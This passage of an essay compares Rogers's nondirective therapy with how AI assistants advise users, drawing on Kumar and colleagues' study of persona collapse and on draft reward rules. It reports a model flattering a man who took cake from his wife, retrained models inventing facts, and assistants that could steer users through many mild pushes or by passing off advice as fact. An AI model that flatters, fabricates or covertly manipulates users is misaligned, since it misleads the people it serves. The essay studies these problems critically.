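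Danger to other people is easier to settle in principle. Grant's argument rests on people's right to direct their own lives, which doesn't include a right to endanger anyone else's. Under the British genetic counselors' code, AGNC's *Code of Ethics* (2021), members should support decisions free from coercion and keep confidences, but may disclose information when there is a significant risk to others. Several geneticists told Eichinger and colleagues that they stop being nondirective when too much is at stake, for example when an acutely ill newborn might have a treatable condition. In that case the parents are deciding for someone else, so a doctor can press them and still hold that adults choose for themselves.

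The hard cases are those in which people knowingly risk their own lives. Suppose a user wants to climb alone in winter and asks for a packing list. An assistant that mentions the danger once is informing him, but if it repeats the warning in every reply, it is trying to change his mind. A developer can reasonably prioritize nondirectiveness after the first warning in this case, but not when a user has been putting his papers in order and may be planning suicide.

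### A belief that may be wrong

Kumar and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, an online forum post in which a man asks whether he is wrong to take fatty food away from his wife. She has no gallbladder, and eating too much fat makes her miserable for the night. He describes removing a slice of cake while other people scowl at him. The model praised his "genuine concern" and hardly faulted him.

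A nondirective therapist would not have praised him. Accepting his feelings means recognizing that he worries about his wife and resents the scowls. Agreeing that he may take her cake is endorsement, and Rogers's standard of neither approval nor disapproval rules out both endorsement and scolding. The reply's endorsement was therefore wrong by the standards of both honesty and nondirectiveness, but the two may conflict over whether the assistant should go on to challenge him.

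Witty accepts that clients' beliefs are sometimes distorted. Client-centered therapists don't correct them, because teaching would make the therapist an authority again. They expect the beliefs to become more realistic as clients feel understood. One client, Lourdes, began therapy grateful to her mother for saving her from a life of sin, and after a year came to see the same behavior as cruelty. An assistant may have only one message to respond in, so it can't count on that kind of change.

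Kumar and colleagues studied whether models can learn when to challenge someone and how to do it constructively. They sorted replies by how comforting or challenging they were, and by whether they engaged the person's own judgment and the facts. This gave five types:

- Healer: comforts the person and engages their judgment.
- Stoic: challenges the person and engages their judgment.
- Technician: gives neutral, practical help.
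- Enabler: comforts the person but accepts unsupported claims or takes over their decision.
- Doomer: challenges the person harshly and offers no way forward.

They first compared popular human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 91 and 99.8 percent of the models' replies were of the Healer type, compared with 46 percent of the human ones. To summarize the variety, the researchers calculated an effective number of types from the share *p* of each:

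- effective number = exp(−sum of *p* × ln *p*)

A helper who uses all five types equally scores 5, and one who always uses the same type scores 1. Humans scored 3.87, and the models scored between 1.01 and 1.45. Kumar and colleagues call the models' narrower range persona collapse.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault from Rogers's point of view. A therapist who met every client with the same acceptance would probably also produce mostly Healer replies and look as collapsed as the models. On the scale for judgment and facts, replies also score high for gently pointing out inconsistencies, which a strict follower of Rogers would avoid. But orders such as "just leave him" score low, which is consistent with his approach.

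The researchers also compared public versions of Olmo from different stages of training. The share of Healer replies was 27 percent after pretraining, 70 percent after instruction tuning, 78 percent after DPO and 74 percent in the final model. Most of the increase came before any preference training, which suggests that raters' preferences don't explain all of a model's habits. But the comparison is about reassurance rather than advice, and the stages differ in more than their training method.

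Training Olmo to imitate the human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. On posts where the human reply was Stoic, 57 to 68 percent of the imitating models' replies were Doomer. One model's reply to the man with the cake was that he was in the wrong and needed to work on his attitude. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience giving advice ranked each imitating model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

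Kumar and colleagues then used the human replies to choose an approach and let the model find its own words:

1. A model reconstructed a rationale that could have led to each human reply.
2. Olmo wrote six replies to each post, three of them with the rationale in view.
3. A judge picked the one whose approach came closest to the human reply, and the researchers trained Olmo on it.
4. They then applied reinforcement learning. The reward averaged five ratings, for tone, understanding of the situation, truthfulness, potential harm and needless length, with the last two reversed.

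After all four steps, the model pushed back in 51 percent of the cases where a judge thought a challenge was warranted and 6 percent of the cases where the judge thought it wasn't. The imitating models pushed back about as often when it was warranted, but at least 11 percent of the time when it wasn't. The four-step model's reply to the man with the cake pointed out the restriction on his wife's autonomy and suggested a way forward. The man had asked whether he was wrong, so Brodley might have accepted a frank answer as following his lead.

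The original model rarely challenged anyone, even though its internal state contained information about when a challenge was called for. The researchers trained a simple classifier on that state, taken just after the model had read a post. The classifier identified 75 percent of the posts that called for a constructive challenge, while the model's replies gave one to only 5 percent of those posts. A classifier using simpler features of the text did nearly as well across the types, so the result may not reflect any deep understanding. It also doesn't establish that the model used the information.

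A second group of 159 people compared the retrained model with the original. They were equally likely to choose either model as the one the person would prefer now, but 56 percent of the time they expected the retrained model to help more in the long run. They also rated its replies as slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, though the automatic judges had predicted less harm. The long-run benefit is unconfirmed, because the raters were judging other people's problems and nobody checked later how the people who posted them were doing.

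A model taught to challenge people might also base a challenge on an invented fact, which could do more harm than a false reflection and could damage a marriage. After the third step, the model sometimes asserted things that weren't in the post. For example, it mentioned "the recent loss" to a parent whose son had overdosed but was alive. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it learned this from rationales containing guesses that went beyond the text.

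I think the conflict here is real but narrower than it looks. The assistant can correct a mistake about a checkable fact, such as the date of a bonus. It knows less than the user does about his wife's motives, so the honest response is to acknowledge his view of them without confirming it, as a nondirective therapist would. The conflict remains when the user's own account contains the evidence against his view and he hasn't asked for an opinion.

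### Ordinary tasks

A programmer pastes in a function that returns the wrong totals and writes, "Fix this." An assistant that answered "You're frustrated that the totals keep coming out wrong" would be following Rogers poorly, as ELIZA did. The programmer has already chosen the topic and the goal, so correcting the function carries out his decision and falls entirely under Brodley's rule about requests.

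A conflict could still arise through training. A developer who rewarded reflection in every conversation might get a model that asks about feelings when a programmer wants help with code. Training on human conversations can also damage unrelated skills. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo on the forum replies, its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 83 to 60 percent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 91 to 73 percent. When they instead trained it on replies written by a copy of itself, no score changed by more than 3 points. Even randomly chosen replies from the copy left the skills intact. A developer can probably avoid most of the damage by having the model write its own training examples.

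Some tasks do involve a personal decision. If the woman asks for a resignation letter, the assistant should write it. Asking whether she is sure, or drafting a request for a leave of absence instead, would reopen a decision she has already made. The assistant could mention the bonus when it gives her the letter.

### A service with a goal of its own

Operators, the companies that build products on a model, can give the assistant a purpose, such as helping people stop smoking. Suppose a man using such a service writes the night before his quit date that he'd rather put it off. A person-centered counselor might reply, "Tomorrow feels too soon." A counselor using motivational interviewing might also remind him that last week he was worried about his daughter noticing the smell.

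Witty reports that Rogers told an interviewer in 1985 that therapists should have goals only for themselves, a view that leaves little room for the counselor's addition. But the man joined a service with a plain purpose when he could have opened a general assistant, so reminding him of his own reason holds him to a goal he chose. The reminder still steers him, because the counselor picked a reason to quit and could have picked a reason to wait.

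The conflict is worse when the user doesn't share the goal or doesn't know about it. An employer might sign its staff up for such a service to lower its insurance costs, or a subscription company might instruct an assistant to talk people out of canceling. NSGC requires genetic counselors to describe their services accurately, disclose conflicts of interest and never exploit clients for an institution's profit. A developer could ask the same of operators. If the assistant told the smoker that the service exists to help him quit, he could discount what it says accordingly.

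Disclosure doesn't settle how hard the assistant may push. If the man thinks it over and decides to keep smoking, an operator that measures success by how many users quit will still want the assistant to push. The shared goal also covers only smoking, so if he mentions that he is thinking of leaving his wife, the service should not steer him on that.

### Three ways to write the objective

A developer has to turn all this into something that a training program can score. The simplest option is a penalty on any reply that directs the user. A permission rule would penalize only direction that the user hasn't asked for or agreed to. A limit on steering would apply only to choices that are the user's own, such as whom to live with or what work to do, and would penalize a reply only if it pushes too hard toward one option. Each rule can take the same form:

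- score = helpfulness − 6 if the reply breaks the rule

An assistant could answer the woman who keeps thinking she should quit with a reflection, "The thought of leaving keeps coming back," or with a mild opinion, "I'd look for another job first, mainly because you've only a month's savings, but you know better than I do whether it can wait." To use invented numbers, suppose raters score the reflection 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and the opinion 7. If she has just written "Just tell me what you'd do," they score the reflection 3 and the opinion 8. Suppose they also rate the opinion's push toward staying at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, below the limit of 4.

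| Rule | She hasn't asked: reflection | She hasn't asked: opinion | She has asked: reflection | She has asked: opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on direction | **6** | 1 | **3** | 2 |
| Permission | **6** | 1 | 3 | **8** |
| Limit on her own choices | 6 | **7** | 3 | **8** |

The penalty on direction favors reflection even when the user has asked for an opinion, so it would train the evasiveness that Brodley called paternalistic. It also interferes with ordinary tasks. If raters gave 9 to a corrected function with an instruction to use it, and 5 to a question about what the function was for, the penalty would lower the first score to 3 and training would favor the question.

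A deduction of 3 points instead of 6 would help. The reflection would score higher when she hasn't asked, the opinion would score higher when she has, and the programmer would get his correction. But this works only if the deduction is larger than the extra helpfulness raters see in unwanted advice and smaller than the extra helpfulness they see in a wanted answer. If they rated five unrequested tips 4 points above a reflection, the tips would still score higher after a deduction of 3, while a deduction of 5 would keep the programmer from getting his correction.

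The permission rule comes closest to Brodley's practice and gives the most sensible results in the table, but it fails when the user doesn't know what to ask for. Suppose a reply about the bonus scores 9 for helpfulness. Because she didn't ask, the rule lowers the score to 3, and the reply loses to the reflection. The rule would also penalize offering a crisis line to the man who has been putting his papers in order, because he didn't ask for one. The developer could exempt facts and emergencies, but then the model might learn to phrase advice as fact, a loophole that the MITI also has.

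Permission is also easy to obtain. A model could end every reply with "Would you like a suggestion?", and most people would say yes out of politeness. The woman could also write at the start that she wants blunt advice throughout, and the assistant could direct her for forty replies without breaking the rule. Brodley, however, was thinking of clients who asked for a particular thing at a particular moment.

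The limit on steering doesn't affect coding, and it allows the warning about the bonus if raters don't see it as much of a push. It also restrains an assistant that has permission to give its opinion. If the woman asked for a verdict and got "Don't quit, you'd be mad to give up a steady salary", raters might score the push at 8. The reply would then lose 6 points, and the mild opinion would easily outscore it. However, the mild opinion falls below the limit, so she would also get it when she hadn't asked. The rule would do little about assistants' habit of offering advice too early.

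Someone also has to decide which choices are the user's own. The man with the cake, for example, seems to have thought his wife's diet was partly his to decide. German and Swiss law draws this kind of line for genetic testing, requiring nondirective counseling for prenatal tests, tests that predict a disease in a healthy person, and tests related to family planning. Some of the doctors whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed agreed that reproductive decisions were the main place for nondirectiveness, or the only one. But one doctor dropped the nondirective stance when he or she thought ending a pregnancy was ethically unjustified. If specialists disagree even with a legal boundary to guide them, raters without one will disagree too.

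Finally, limiting the push in each reply doesn't limit the total push over a conversation. An assistant could give the woman twenty mild reasons to stay in her job, each with a push of 3, without breaking the rule. She would notice no pressure in any single reply, but might still stay because of the twenty reasons together.
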